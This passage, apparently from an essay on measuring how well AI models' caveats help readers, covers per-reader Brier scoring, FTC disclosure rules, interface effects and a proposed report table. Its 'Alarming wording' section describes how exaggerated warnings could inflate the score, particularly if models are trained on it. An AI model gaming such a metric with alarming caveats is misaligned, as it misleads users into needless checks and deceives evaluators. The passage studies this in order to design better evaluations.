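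Devic and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that a tool people learn to distrust costs more in the end. They cite a hospital tool that was poor at detecting sepsis. The way it was implemented also made staff distrust it so much that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. The example is only loosely relevant, since it doesn't involve caveats. A better argument for paying for some reader tests is that they show which cheaper measures are reliable. Devic and colleagues note that ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, agreed with people's judgements, while BLEU, a similar score for translations, sometimes did not. They want researchers to find out whether calibration measures predict how well people make decisions.

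An average can hide differences between readers. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that half of its readers are 100% sure of every answer while the other half are 60% sure. Their average belief is 80%, which matches the model's accuracy and would have a Brier score of 0.16. But each reader's own score is 0.20, which is worse. The evaluator should therefore score each reader before averaging, and report results separately for groups that are likely to differ. Similarly, the FTC judges an advertisement aimed at older people from the point of view of older people, including those with poor sight or hearing.

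A model's developer may also not control the app that displays its answers. An app could show a well-written caveat in pale grey or cut off the end of the answer. Under the FTC's approach, a disclosure that disappears on a phone is inadequate even if it is clear on a computer. An AI system's score likewise applies to the model and interface together. An evaluator should therefore use the same interface when comparing models and the same answers when comparing interfaces.

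#### Alarming wording

If caveats are scored only by their effect on readers, a developer could try to raise the score by writing "This dose could kill you" beside every doubtful number. Including right answers in the test makes this less rewarding. In the example with 100 answers, ten of the 25 that carry a caveat are right, so a reader who registers a caveat should be 40% sure of the answer. If alarming wording lowered the reader's confidence to 5%, the gain per reader who registered the caveat would fall from 0.0625 to about 0.032.

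But alarming wording may also get more attention. If it raised the share of readers who registered the caveat from 40% to 80%, the total gain would be about 0.0255, compared with 0.025 for the honest wording, so the Brier score can't separate the two. Counting needless checks would separate them, because twice as many readers would register a caveat on a right answer. A test that lasts one session would also miss what happens once people learn that most alarms are false. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the caveat is true as well as whether it works, particularly if developers train models on the score.

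#### Careless readers

It can be fair to mark a model down because people didn't read what it wrote. Under the FTC's policy statement, an advertiser is not responsible for every misunderstanding, such as a belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But the FTC also recognises that reasonable people often don't read a whole advertisement. Likewise, a reader who misses a sentence at the end of a long answer about painkillers is behaving normally.

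Random assignment also removes much of the unfairness. Both groups contain about the same number of careless readers, so carelessness alone doesn't produce a difference between them. If more readers give a safe dose when the pharmacist sentence comes right after the limit, the sentence's position caused the improvement, and the developer can change that position more easily than it can change how people read. An evaluation of wording doesn't have to decide whether a reader deserves blame for missing the sentence.

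### A proposal for reporting

No single figure covers all of this. A reasonable approach would be to report presence, targeting and reader effect separately. This is a proposal, not an established standard. For the example with 100 answers, the report could look like this:

| Part of the report | What the evaluator measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Share of wrong answers that carry a caveat | 75% |
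| Targeting | Share of caveats that are on wrong answers | 60% |
| Targeting | Likelihood ratio: 75% of wrong answers carry a caveat, and 12.5% of right ones | 6 |
| Reader effect | Errors caught | 3 of 20 |
| Reader effect | Needless checks | 2 |
| Reader effect | Gain in Brier score | 0.025 |

The errors caught and needless checks should be differences from the group without caveats. The example assumes that this group checks nothing.

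Evaluators can calculate presence and targeting automatically for thousands of answers, as long as they know which answers are wrong. They should base targeting on the model's actual record rather than the usual meaning of its hedges, because Duan and colleagues found that the meanings people give to uncertainty words only partly match how models use them. Measuring reader effect requires human participants, so evaluators would use a smaller sample, report a margin of error, and describe the readers and the interface.

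A developer can also use the separate figures to decide what to change. If presence is low, the model is leaving out caveats it should include. If presence is high but the likelihood ratio is near 1, the model is attaching caveats almost at random, and putting them in bigger type would only lead readers to make more needless checks. In the example, the caveats are fairly well targeted but readers catch few errors. The developer can then use the recall and checking data to find out whether most readers missed the caveat or noticed it but had no practical way to check the dose. If most missed it, the developer should move it.
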